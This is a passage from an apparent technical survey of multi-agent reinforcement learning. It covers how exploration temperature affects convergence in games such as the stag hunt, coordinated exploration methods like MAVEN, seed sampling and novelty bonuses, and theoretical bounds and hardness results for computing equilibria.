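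Many programs use epsilon-greedy exploration, which has different thresholds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that an epsilon-greedy agent's policy stays fixed until a different action has the highest estimated value, then changes abruptly. A hunter that prefers stag chooses it with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, so stag remains the better choice for its partner until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 50%. Softmax hunters begin to abandon stag while they are still choosing it 92.5% of the time, because each chooses stag less often as the other becomes less reliable.

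*Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (2025) describes the usual options as keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed or lowering it from 1 towards 0, often exponentially. If $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, the hunters begin by playing at random. Hare looks better under random play, so independent hunters don't end up choosing stag at any rate of decay. Optimistic updates, from the previous section, would favour stag because its best result is higher. In *Kant-Q* (2026), which covers symmetric games, agents share a random seed and try the same action at every step for a fixed number of steps, then all act greedily. Hunters exploring this way would never hunt stag alone, so they would compare 4 for stag with 3 for hare and choose stag.

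### When exploration makes learning settle

In competitive games, exploration can stop the endless cycling of Section 2's gradient learners in matching pennies. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved this for networks of agents whose payoffs, after rescaling, always add up to zero. If every agent has a positive temperature, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and smooth Q-learning converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action a positive probability.

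In matching pennies at $T = 0.1$, each loop around the equilibrium ends about 47% closer to it than it began. Exploration adds this stability without moving the equilibrium in this game, which is still an even split between heads and tails. But the proof assumes continuous time. If the agents change their log-odds in steps of size $\eta$, they spiral inwards only when $\eta$ is below about $2T$, or 0.2 here. With larger steps, they spiral outwards despite the exploration.

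In larger networks, it matters that every agent explores. In one experiment, seven agents each tried to match the next agent's action and differ from the previous one's. When only the first three explored, agents 4 and 6 ended with different policies in different runs, but every run reached the same result when all seven explored. In a two-agent game, it was enough for one agent to explore.

Outside competitive games, a small positive temperature may not be enough. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) found that two agents with two actions each always reach a resting point if both explore, but there can be three such points below a critical temperature. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that learning converges to a single equilibrium in any game with $N$ agents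 if every agent's temperature satisfies

$$T > \delta(N-1)$$

Here $\delta$ is the most that one agent can change another's payoff for a given action by switching its own. A temperature that meets this condition is safe but can be far higher than necessary. In the stag hunt $\delta$ is 4, so the condition requires a temperature above 4, although there is only one equilibrium at temperatures from 0.279 upwards. At a temperature of 4, the hunters choose stag 42% of the time and earn about 2.4 on average, less than either would earn by always hunting hare.

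Stability and payoff can therefore conflict. In 35 randomly generated games, the agents' total payoff usually fell as the temperature rose. The same researchers also proved that, in networks of two-agent games, agents that keep cycling can earn at least as much in total as they would at equilibrium, provided their regret per round shrinks to zero and their average play approaches the equilibrium.

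The factor $N-1$ makes the required exploration grow with the size of the group because it assumes that every agent affects every other. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the number of agents that directly affect each agent. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the condition is $T > 2\delta$ whether there are 10 agents or 1,000. In the paper's simulations, the temperature needed for convergence stayed flat as a ring grew, but rose in proportion to the number of agents when all were connected.

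*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended this to random networks, where the safe temperature depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours and on how closely the payoffs align. The paper's main theorem omits the payoff factor, but the lemma behind it includes it. The factor is necessary because doubling every payoff doubles the temperature needed. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, learning converged at temperatures below 2 with more than 150 agents when each pair had a 5% chance of being connected, which gave each agent about 7 neighbours. With a 75% chance, it could fail with as few as 25 agents, each with about 18 neighbours.

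Shared interests usually make learning easier, but they can also create many equilibria, and it takes more exploration to reduce these to one. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found the same pattern in large random games, where the critical temperature rose as payoffs became more aligned.

All these results concern repeated play of a fixed payoff table. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extended the analysis to Markov games, using agents with a critic and an entropy bonus. They proved that if every agent plays all its actions with positive probability at an equilibrium, learning without exploration fails to converge to it from some nearby policies. In a two-state version of matching pennies with a discount factor of 0.95, learning was chaotic without exploration. With an entropy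 weight of 0.1, it converged to the equilibrium from all ten sampled starting points.

Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment, and both agents earn nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 0.5, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. With the entropy weight at 1.5, all of them did, because exploration weakened the preference for defection and let the agents discover the benefits of a healthy environment. At weights of 3 and 5.5, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperation. The analysis assumes that value estimates adapt much faster than policies. In the matching pennies simulations, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the policy's.

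### Choosing a schedule

The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every reward in the stag hunt were ten times larger, the tipping point would be 2.8 instead of 0.28. The weight on the entropy bonus plays a similar role in policy-gradient training. It is safer to set this weight and the reward scale together, because changing the reward scale also changes how much the agents explore.

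In competitive games, the theory supports starting a new run with plenty of exploration and lowering it slowly enough for the agents to settle at each level. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove propose this as a way to approach a Nash equilibrium. Regularised self-play, covered in the section on training against opponents, builds on a similar idea.

The 2024 network study adds a rule for when to stop. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most an agent could gain by changing its policy alone is

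$$T\Big(\max_i \ln x_i - \sum_i x_i \ln x_i\Big)$$

For the stag hunters at a temperature of 0.25, this is only 0.025. The training program lowers the temperature of whichever agent has the most to gain, waits for all the agents' policies to settle, and repeats. When the policies no longer settle, it returns to the last stable set. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this method generally brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. Like centralised training, it requires a program with access to every agent's policy.

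Agents don't all need the same exploration rate. The network results allow lower rates for agents with few neighbours, and in simulations with 200 agents, Leonte and colleagues found that sparsely connected communities settled with less exploration than dense ones. They suggest giving each community its own rate, but have not proved that this works. In a competitive network, the guarantee no longer holds if any agent's rate is zero.

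More exploration could improve the policies of a team that has already settled, but it could also make them worse. It is therefore sensible to save the current policies before raising the temperature well past any likely tipping point and lowering it slowly. The old and new policies are best compared with exploration switched off, because even a good convention earns less while everyone is experimenting. If the new policies do worse, the saved ones can be restored. Restarting from scratch is an alternative, but only if the starting policies vary, since hunters that always start near random play will end at hare every time.

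This advice goes beyond what anyone has proved. The tipping points above assume exact payoffs, two actions and smooth updates, whereas a neural network learns from noisy samples and may tip earlier. At a temperature of 0.27, the hunters choose stag 95.3% of the time, and a run of bad luck that takes both below 89.4% is enough to tip them away from stag. In a large Markov game, the tipping point is usually impossible to calculate in advance, so finding a good peak means trying several and repeating each one.

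## Exploring as a team when rewards are rare

Raising the exploration temperature helps only if random actions sometimes lead to a reward. In many team tasks they almost never do. Suppose four agents earn a reward only if each picks the one right action out of five, three steps in a row. That takes 12 correct choices, so agents acting at random succeed about once in 244 million ($5^{12}$) attempts. Epsilon-greedy exploration does far worse if the agents currently favour wrong actions. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, each agent picks the right action only 2% of the time, and the team needs a trillion times as many attempts.

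If each correct step earned a reward, the team would find the first step after about 625 attempts, then search for the second from there, and would need only about 1,900 attempts for all three. The methods below are for problems where the designer doesn't know the intermediate steps and so can't reward them. Some link the agents' random choices, and others add an artificial reward, called an intrinsic reward, for behaviour that may lead somewhere useful. Relative overgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the agents find the reward but misjudge the actions that lead to it.

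### One random plan for the whole team

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) links the agents' choices through a shared random label $z$, such as a number from 1 to 16. A higher-level policy draws one label at the start of each episode and gives it to every agent. The agents' action values depend on the label, so each label stands for a joint plan that the team follows until the episode ends.

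MAVEN builds on QMIX, where more random exploration can backfire. Both agents receive the payoff in this table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After training on every joint action equally often, QMIX valued A–A at 6.08 and C–C at 11.87, so the agents chose C–C and missed the best payoff, which came from A–A. The loss was small, but a theorem in the paper implies that QMIX would still miss A–A if its payoff were 15. The researchers also derived a lower bound on the probability that QMIX settles on the wrong action in such games, and this bound rises with the exploration rate.

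Q-learning trains the agents' values for each label, and the episode's return trains the higher-level policy to pick better labels. To stop all the labels from producing the same behaviour, MAVEN also maximises the mutual information between the label and the trajectory $\tau$, which is the record of what the team did:

$$I(z;\tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau) \;\ge\; H(z) + \mathbb{E}\left(\log q(z \mid \tau)\right)$$

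Here $H$ is entropy and $q$ is a network that guesses the label from the team's behaviour. With 16 equally likely labels, the mutual information is $\ln 16 = 2.77$ if the behaviour always gives the label away, and 0 if every label leads to the same behaviour. The full objective adds this lower bound to the return and subtracts the Q-learning error, each with its own weight:

$$\max\; J_{\text{return}} + \lambda_1\left(H(z) + \mathbb{E}\log q(z \mid \tau)\right) - \lambda_2 L_Q$$

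A shared label makes the agents stick to a plan, but it doesn't indicate which plan is right. If the 16 labels started out as random plans for the four-agent problem, the chance that one of them was correct would be about 1 in 15 million. The method needs a task that rewards partly successful plans. After training, it also needs a way to give every agent the same label at the start of each episode.

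In a game of ten successive payoff tables, MAVEN reached the best possible return of 13, while QMIX stopped at 10. MAVEN also beat QMIX in corridor and 6h_vs_8z, two of the hardest StarCraft scenarios, but Yu and colleagues' independent PPO, which has no shared plan, later won most of its battles in both. A more specific test used a map with a short and a long route to the enemy. When the researchers closed the short route halfway through training, MAVEN switched to the long one, but QMIX never recovered.

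### Separate plans for agents that pool their data

In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) study agents that learn about the same environment and pool their data but don't affect one another's rewards. An example is a web service with one agent for each user. The researchers argue that efficient exploration in this setting requires adaptivity (using new data at once), commitment (sticking to plans that take several steps) and diversity (dividing up the search).

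Familiar methods lack at least one of these. Agents that add the same optimism bonus to the same data all search the same place. Each agent can instead draw a random model that fits the data so far and act as if it were true, but an agent that draws a new model at every step keeps changing its plan. In one test, a prize lay at one end of a chain of 100 positions, and the agents didn't know which end. Each agent started in the middle and had 150 steps. An agent that picks a new direction at random on every step has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching either end.

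In seed sampling, each agent draws a random seed once and keeps it. When the rewards of different options are unrelated, agent $k$'s estimate for one option is

$$\hat\theta_k = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_k$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and uncertainty from everyone's data so far and $z_k$ is the agent's seed for that option. Suppose the mean is 0 and the uncertainty 10. An agent with a seed of 1.5 values the option at 15 and goes to try it, while one with a seed of −1 values it at −10 and looks elsewhere. If the first results move the mean to 4 and the uncertainty to 1, the two estimates become 5.5 and 3. The agents still differ, but much less.

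With ten routes of unknown value, 100 agents using seed sampling had the same average regret as 100,000 using optimism bonuses. In a search for the best path through a network of 100 points, total regret was 49.9% higher with optimism bonuses than with seed sampling, and 191% higher when agents drew a new model at every step. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that with enough agents learning to balance a pole, seed sampling led to a high reward within 20 seconds of learning, while the alternatives improved slowly or not at all.

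The four agents in the opening example all have to be right at the same time, so giving each agent an independent seed would not help them. They need to share a plan, and separate copies of the team should try different plans. A training program that runs many simulations in parallel could arrange this by giving each copy of the team its own seed for all four agents to share.

### Rewards for novelty

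An intrinsic reward gives agents something to pursue before they have found any task reward. The usual form adds a weighted bonus to the task reward:

$$r_i = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_i^{\text{int}}, \qquad \text{for example} \quad r_i^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i(s_i)}}$$

where $N_i(s_i)$ is how often agent $i$ has visited its current position. The main objection is that the bonus can crowd out the task. Suppose a task pays 1 on completion, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and the weighted bonus is 0.05 a step. A team that finishes in 20 steps earns 2 in total, and a team that wanders for the whole episode earns 5. The bonus shrinks as places become familiar, but this takes a long time if there are many of them.

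Separate bonuses also lead to duplicate search, because every agent earns a reward for entering the same unexplored room. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares novelty scores across agents to prevent this. Suppose one agent has visited a room 100 times and another four times. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. A "covering" reward goes only to agents whose score is above the average, so the second agent earns 0.5 for entering and the first earns nothing. A "burrowing" reward goes only to agents whose score is below the average, which keeps each agent in the areas it knows better than the others do. In a leader-follower version, the first agent burrows and the rest cover.

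A third weakness is that a combination of positions can be new even when each agent already knows its own position well. Two robots may each have visited a switch and a door many times without one ever holding the switch while the other tried the door. In *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024), agents that used only their own novelty scores solved none of the three test tasks. Agents that also used their teammates' scores did better, and those with an extra reward for influencing their teammates' exploration did best.

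Counting joint positions soon becomes impractical, since four robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 100 million of them. The six pairs of robots have only 10,000 joint positions each, or 60,000 in total. If the reward depends on one robot being at the switch and another at the door, counts for that pair are enough. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) describes a similar 2021 method, which guides agents towards shared goals in restricted parts of the state space. Such methods depend on a good choice of what to count.

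*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that novelty bonuses based on each agent's own state worked better than bonuses based on the joint state. The choice of tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the 2024 result. These tasks mostly reward progress at every step, such as moving a package closer to its goal, so the task reward can guide the agents towards useful combinations of states without help from the bonus.

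### Rewards for influence

Another approach is to reward an agent for affecting what happens to a teammate. Wang et al. (2020), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, propose two versions. The first measures how much knowing agent $j$'s state and action improves predictions of agent $i$'s next state:

$$I_{j \to i} = \mathbb{E}\left(\log \frac{p(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i, s_j, a_j)}{p(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)}\right)$$

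This draws agents to places where they can interact, and coordination is often useful there. However, it rewards harmful influence as much as helpful influence. In the earlier corridor example, the first robot's step succeeds 80% of the time if the second robot keeps clear and 20% if it blocks the way. If the second robot does each half the time, its influence is 0.19 whether it blocks or keeps clear, so it is rewarded equally for both.

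The second version measures the effect on the teammate's expected return instead. If a successful step is worth 1, keeping clear raises the first robot's expected reward by 0.3 compared with the average, and blocking lowers it by 0.3. But this requires an estimate of the teammate's returns, which is hard to learn before any robot has found a reward.

### Measuring one agent's contribution

Aydeniz and colleagues aim to reward each agent for what it adds to the team's search. Their counterfactual conditional likelihood reward starts by comparing agent $i$'s observation $o_t^i$ with the one it would have had by staying as it was, $o_{t-1}^i$, given what its teammates observe:

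$$r_i = \log p(o_t^i \mid o_t^{-i}) - \log p(o_{t-1}^i \mid o_t^{-i})$$

The program estimates these likelihoods by counting. It compresses each observation to four numbers and stores the team's combined observations from the episode so far. It then counts how many of agent $i$'s stored observations lie near the new one ($n_{\text{new}}$) and near the previous one ($n_{\text{old}}$). The team's combined observation determines how near is near enough. The score is

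$$r_i \approx \psi(n_{\text{new}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{old}}+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. On its own, this score would favour familiar observations. The published algorithm reverses the sign and pays $\ln(1+e^{-r_i})$, up to a maximum of 5. An agent that moves from a spot with 20 neighbours to one with two earns 2.21, and the reverse move earns 0.12. An agent whose observation doesn't change earns 0.69, so standing still pays better than returning to familiar ground.

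The main test used simulated rovers that received a team reward only at the end of an episode, and only if enough of them had observed a target at the same time. With two targets and teams of six to ten rovers, a baseline that rewarded each rover for the variety of its own observations did moderately well, and the counterfactual reward did better. When a whole team of three to six rovers had to reach one distant target together, the baseline failed and the counterfactual reward succeeded. Maps of the rovers' movements showed the baseline rovers clustering in the same areas.

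Agents learned faster with a mixture of the two rewards when there were two targets, but the mixture helped less when there was one. The method also outperformed individual exploration in three tasks in which three agents faced an adversary. These results, from ten runs per setting, address duplicate search directly. But individual exploration was the only comparison, so they don't show whether the method beats shared novelty scores or influence rewards. In the rover tasks, the program also multiplied the bonus by a target's value when a rover came within range, which a designer could not arrange without knowing what the targets were. Aydeniz and colleagues expect the estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

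### Deciding how much each agent should explore

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tackle crowding out by adjusting the weight of the bonus. Their bonus is based on successor distance, a learned measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another, and pays for reaching states far from any visited earlier in the episode. The overall weight falls as the team's smoothed return $\bar R$ rises:

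$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(R_{\text{target}}-\bar R)}}$$

Each agent also has its own multiplier, which depends on the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its bonus:

$$Q_i = \frac{\mu_i^2}{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(1+\lambda(Q_i-0.5),\; 0.1,\; 2\right)$$

With $\lambda = 3$, an agent whose bonus has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 1.9, but the multiplier drops to 0.1 if the standard deviation is 2. The reasoning is that an erratic bonus leads to erratic exploration, which disrupts the team.

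The researchers compared methods on seven simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows mean returns for four of the tasks. In the corridor, two groups of four agents have to pass each other in a narrow gap. In tag, six agents chase two. The battle has 27 marines against 30, and the ant is a walking robot in which a separate agent controls each leg. COIN combines rewards for curiosity and influence.

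| Method | Corridor | Tag | Battle | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1477 | 3622 | 0.430 | 1659 |
| Fixed bonus | −259 | 3542 | 0.449 | 2509 |
| COIN | −2729 | 216 | 0.120 | 2724 |
| MAVEN | −1584 | 2329 | 0.238 | 2282 |
| Schedule only | −552 | 3392 | 0.141 | 2583 |
| Multipliers only | −20 | 3823 | 0.448 | 2577 |
| Schedule and multipliers | 190 | 4930 | 0.447 | 2940 |

Crowding out is a real problem. COIN and MAVEN did worse than no bonus in three of these four tasks. In the battle, raising a fixed bonus weight to 0.3 cut the return to below 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 cut it nearly to zero.

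The case for the full method is weaker than the averages suggest. In every task except Tag, at least one of the other methods was statistically tied with it. In the corridor, a fixed bonus averaged −259 with a standard deviation of 708, so the difference between it and the full method could be due to chance. The full method's results there varied much less between runs, though, with a standard deviation of 224.

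In the corridor, the multipliers seem to matter more than the schedule. If the schedule tracks the same return as the table, a return of 190 leaves the weight at 0.46, barely below its ceiling of 0.5. The multipliers reduce exploration by agents at the bottleneck, where the bonus is erratic because it depends on teammates, whereas influence rewards would send agents there. Reducing exploration at the bottleneck makes sense if the agents keep colliding, but it could be a mistake if the team hasn't yet discovered what to do there.

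The choice of bonus also matters. With bonuses based on randomness, prediction error or visit counts, corridor returns averaged between −1097 and −1626, about the same as with no bonus. These bonuses were similarly reliable for every agent, so the multipliers could not distinguish between agents.

### Exploring without giving up what works

Son and colleagues' method, EFXplorer, replaces the weighted sum with a constraint. It seeks as much novelty as possible while the task return stays at least as high as under the previous policy $\hat\pi$:

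$$\max_\pi \sum_i J_i^{\text{int}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge J^{\text{task}}(\hat\pi)$$

Each agent has an exploration budget, which works as a target for how much novelty to collect. At each step, the program compares the action's task advantage $A^{\text{task}}$ with the agent's surplus $S_i$, the novelty it expects to collect in the rest of the episode minus what remains of the target. The smaller of the two decides what the agent learns from:

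$$\min(A^{\text{task}}, S_i)$$

EFXplorer's policy update uses an action's task advantage if that is smaller than the agent's surplus over its target, and the action's novelty advantage otherwise. Suppose an action has a task advantage of −3 and a novelty advantage of 5. A weighted sum with $\beta = 1$ gives +2 and makes the action more likely. In EFXplorer, an agent on course to meet its target has a surplus of at least 0, so the update uses −3 and makes the action less likely. But if the agent is more than 3 short of its target, the update uses the novelty advantage, so a target that is too high can still disrupt the team.

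The program raises or lowers the targets during training. It takes the episodes whose task return exceeded a running average, picks the most novel one, and moves the targets towards it. On a task where four agents push a heavy package, the normalised return after six million steps was 0.76 with adjustable targets and 0.16 with fixed ones.

In a simulated battle of five marines against six, EFXplorer reached a normalised return of 0.80 and won 60% of its battles, while weighted sums with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 1 stayed near a return of 0.30. Its marines learned to stay together and draw out a few enemies at a time. On two other tasks, its final returns were about the same as the weighted sum's, averaged over five settings each, and it learned slightly faster. It needs about 1.7 times the training time and twice the memory of MAPPO. Kim and Oh worked on both EFXplorer and the quality-aware budgets,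 so neither set of results is an independent check on the other.

EFXplorer protects a team that already earns some reward, so it is a poor fit for the problem at the start of this section. If every episode earns zero, none exceeds the running average, so the novelty targets stay at their initial values. Quality-aware budgets keep the overall weight high in that case, as long as the target return is well above zero.

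### Matching the method to the problem

| Problem | Method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents abandon a joint plan too early | One shared label per episode | Some plans already earn part of the reward |
| Parallel learners repeat the same search | Seed sampling | Learners pool data and don't affect one another's rewards |
| Teammates search the same places | Covering or counterfactual rewards | Shared scores, or a joint memory during training |
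| Positions are familiar but combinations are new | Shared novelty, or counts for chosen groups | A good choice of what to count |
| One agent has to open the way for another | Rewards for influence on returns | A learned model of how agents affect each other |
| The bonus disrupts a team that is already improving | EFXplorer or quality-aware budgets | A task reward that the agents already receive |

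All this evidence comes from simulations, where a team can easily practise for tens of millions of steps. The 2026 experiments involved at most 27 learning agents. Most measured novelty from a few numbers, such as a position or a joint speed, and Son and colleagues leave camera images to future work. Novelty is harder to define for images, since a change of lighting can make a familiar place look new.

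The tasks also differ in how rare their rewards are. In Son and colleagues' version of the corridor, agents earn a reward whenever they move closer to their goals. The task is difficult because heading straight for the goal causes a jam, but avoiding a jam is much easier than finding a reward that random play almost never reaches. The rover task with one target comes closest to that harder problem, and its teams had at most six members.

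## How many trials learning needs, and what can be guaranteed

Most of the exploration methods in the last two sections have been tested but have no guarantees. Theorists ask how many episodes agents need before their policies are provably close to some target, and the answer depends mostly on the target. A small team can find its best joint policy by trying everything. A large group can reach a weak kind of equilibrium in surprisingly few episodes, but a Nash equilibrium may be infeasible to compute even with a complete description of the game.

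### Optimism about untried joint actions

One way to guarantee enough exploration is to assume the best about anything unfamiliar. The classic example is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002 for single agents and two-player zero-sum games. In a team version, one program chooses every agent's action and repeats four steps:

1. It builds a model of the game. If the agents have tried a joint action often enough in a given state, the model uses the average results. Any other joint action leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward for ever.
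2. It finds the best joint policy in this model.
3. The agents play that policy, and the program records the results.
4. Once a joint action reaches the required number of tries, the recorded averages replace the optimistic assumption.

Either the agents earn roughly what the model predicts, in which case their policy is close to the best possible, or they try something unfamiliar and the model improves. The second case can happen only a limited number of times.

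In the climbing game, the highest payoff is 11, so the program values every untried joint action at 11. Payoffs are fixed, so one try of each is enough, and the program finds A–A within nine plays. A payoff of −30 for A–B doesn't lower the program's estimate for A–A, because it records each joint action's payoff separately and chooses both agents' actions together.

Newer methods replace the fixed number of tries with an optimism bonus like the one in the first section. With $H$ steps in an episode and $n_h(s,a)$ tries of joint action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the optimistic value is roughly

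$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s') + \frac{cH}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}}$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are estimates from the data and $c$ is a constant. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program also keeps a low estimate, with the bonus subtracted, for the opposing agent. It solves the game at each state using both estimates, lets the agents play the solution, and updates the counts.

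Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, give the best bound then known for this approach. To find policies from which neither agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, it needs

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H^3 S A_1 A_2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the numbers of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Take 10 steps, 100 states, five actions each and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a tenth of the highest possible return. The formula gives 2.5 million episodes before constants and logarithms, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this by four. In the worst case, no method can do better than about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, where $A$ is the larger action set, or 500,000 episodes here.

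### Ten agents with five actions

The product $A_1A_2$ is manageable with two agents, but ten agents with five actions each have only 50 individual actions and $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. Trying each joint action once in a single state, at one per second, would take 113 days. For games with several agents and arbitrary rewards, Jin and colleagues give an earlier bound of $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which comes to about $10^{15}$ with the same numbers of steps and states.

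Some of this growth is unavoidable if the goal is the best joint policy. When a team earns a reward for only one of its joint actions and gets no hints about which, any method needs nearly five million tries on average to find it. Guarantees for large groups therefore have to be for something less than the best outcome.

### V-learning

In V-learning, each agent stores one value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, along with a visit count and a policy for that state, so it needs no table of joint actions. An adversarial bandit algorithm sets the policy. It repeatedly chooses among a few options, observes only the reward of the option it chose, and keeps its regret low even if the rewards change in the worst possible way. This suits an agent whose partners are also learning, because the algorithm does not require an action's reward to stay the same.

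At each step, an agent draws an action from its policy and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It then updates the value of the state it was in:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\left(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of visits to the state at that step, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Values start at the highest possible return, which draws agents towards rarely visited states, and are capped at that level. With 10 steps, the tenth visit gets a weight of 0.55 and the hundredth a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 in a plain average. Early data, which relied on poor estimates of the values of later states, therefore loses influence quickly.

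Finally, the agent passes the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to the bandit algorithm for that state, which adjusts the policy. If the reward is 1 and the next state's value is 6, the loss is 0.3. The agent needs to observe the state and its own reward, but not the other agents' actions.

If all agents run this independently, Jin and colleagues prove that they can obtain an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in any Markov game. Both take

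$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where $A$ is the largest number of actions that any single agent has. For the ten agents above, this is 50 million episodes, about 20 million times fewer than the earlier bound. Extra agents add only a logarithmic factor. With two agents in a zero-sum game, optimistic value estimates for joint actions have the better guarantee unless both agents have more than $H^2$ actions, or 100 here. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict which method will be faster on a given task.

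To play the equilibrium, the agents pick a training episode at random, and at each step they replay a policy from an earlier visit to the current state. The set of policies they hold when training ends is not itself the equilibrium. In games with more than two agents or mixed interests, all agents use the same random seed so that they replay policies from the same visit. This gives them the correlated actions that the equilibrium may require. Training needs no communication, but sharing the seed takes one message.

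A coarse correlated equilibrium can still be a poor result. Suppose that, in the team with one rewarded joint action, at least two agents always choose wrongly. No agent can earn a reward by changing only its own action, so the team is at a Nash equilibrium and V-learning's guarantee holds even though the team earns nothing. A stronger bandit algorithm can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by responding differently to its instructions. This stricter condition excludes the rock-paper-scissors pattern from the first section, but it still allows the team that earns nothing. Reaching it multiplies the bound by another factor of $A$.

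### Equilibria that are hard to compute

A Nash equilibrium may be hard to find even when the whole game is known. The evidence comes from PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. In its standard example, End of a Line, two circuits describe a network by giving each point's successor and predecessor. The task is to start from one end of a line and find another end. Another end must exist, but the line may have exponentially many points, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one.

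*Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) summarises proofs that finding a precise approximation of a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for one payoff table and two agents. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in PPAD. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them in polynomial time. The result concerns computing time, so it is separate from the impossibility result for uncoupled dynamics, in which each agent doesn't know the others' payoffs.

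The problem stays in this class when states are added. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that approximating policies that form a Nash equilibrium from every state is also PPAD-complete.

Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium makes the computation easy in a game with a single payoff table, but not necessarily in a Markov game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, studied stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the step number. They used games in which only one agent acts in each state. These games have no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and computing one is hard even with two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated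 Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem stays hard when both agents affect the rewards in each state but only one controls the transitions.

Policies that also depend on the step number avoid this obstacle. A program given the game's rewards and transition probabilities can start at the last step, find a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state, and work backwards. With a discount factor of 1/2, rewards after the first seven steps make up less than 1% of the total, so seven sets of policies are enough for that accuracy, while a discount factor of 0.99 requires 459 sets.

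Garrido-Merchán warns that a method for solving a known game may not help agents learn an unknown one. Working backwards, for example, requires the agents to reach the later states first. Daskalakis and colleagues solve this problem by saving policies that reach each state and treating poorly explored states as R-MAX does. Unlike V-learning, their method outputs policies that depend only on the state and step. The number of episodes it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but its bound of $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ gives $5\times10^{16}$ episodes in the running example, a billion times V-learning's figure.

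### Low regret during training

V-learning's guarantee covers the policy that agents assemble after training, not how well they do during it. In a Markov game, regret compares an agent's return during training with that of the best fixed policy, which may use the whole history of an episode. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no efficient algorithm can in general guarantee low regret for every agent, even if one program controls all the agents and knows the game.

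Their proof repeats a payoff table many times within an episode, with a state that records the last joint action. Suppose the agents used 1,000 pairs of policies during training. An agent considering a deviation could watch its opponent's first few moves, work out which of the 1,000 policies it was facing, and play a best response for the rest of the episode. If this brings no real gain, at least one of the pairs must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original table. An efficient low-regret algorithm would therefore find Nash equilibria efficiently.

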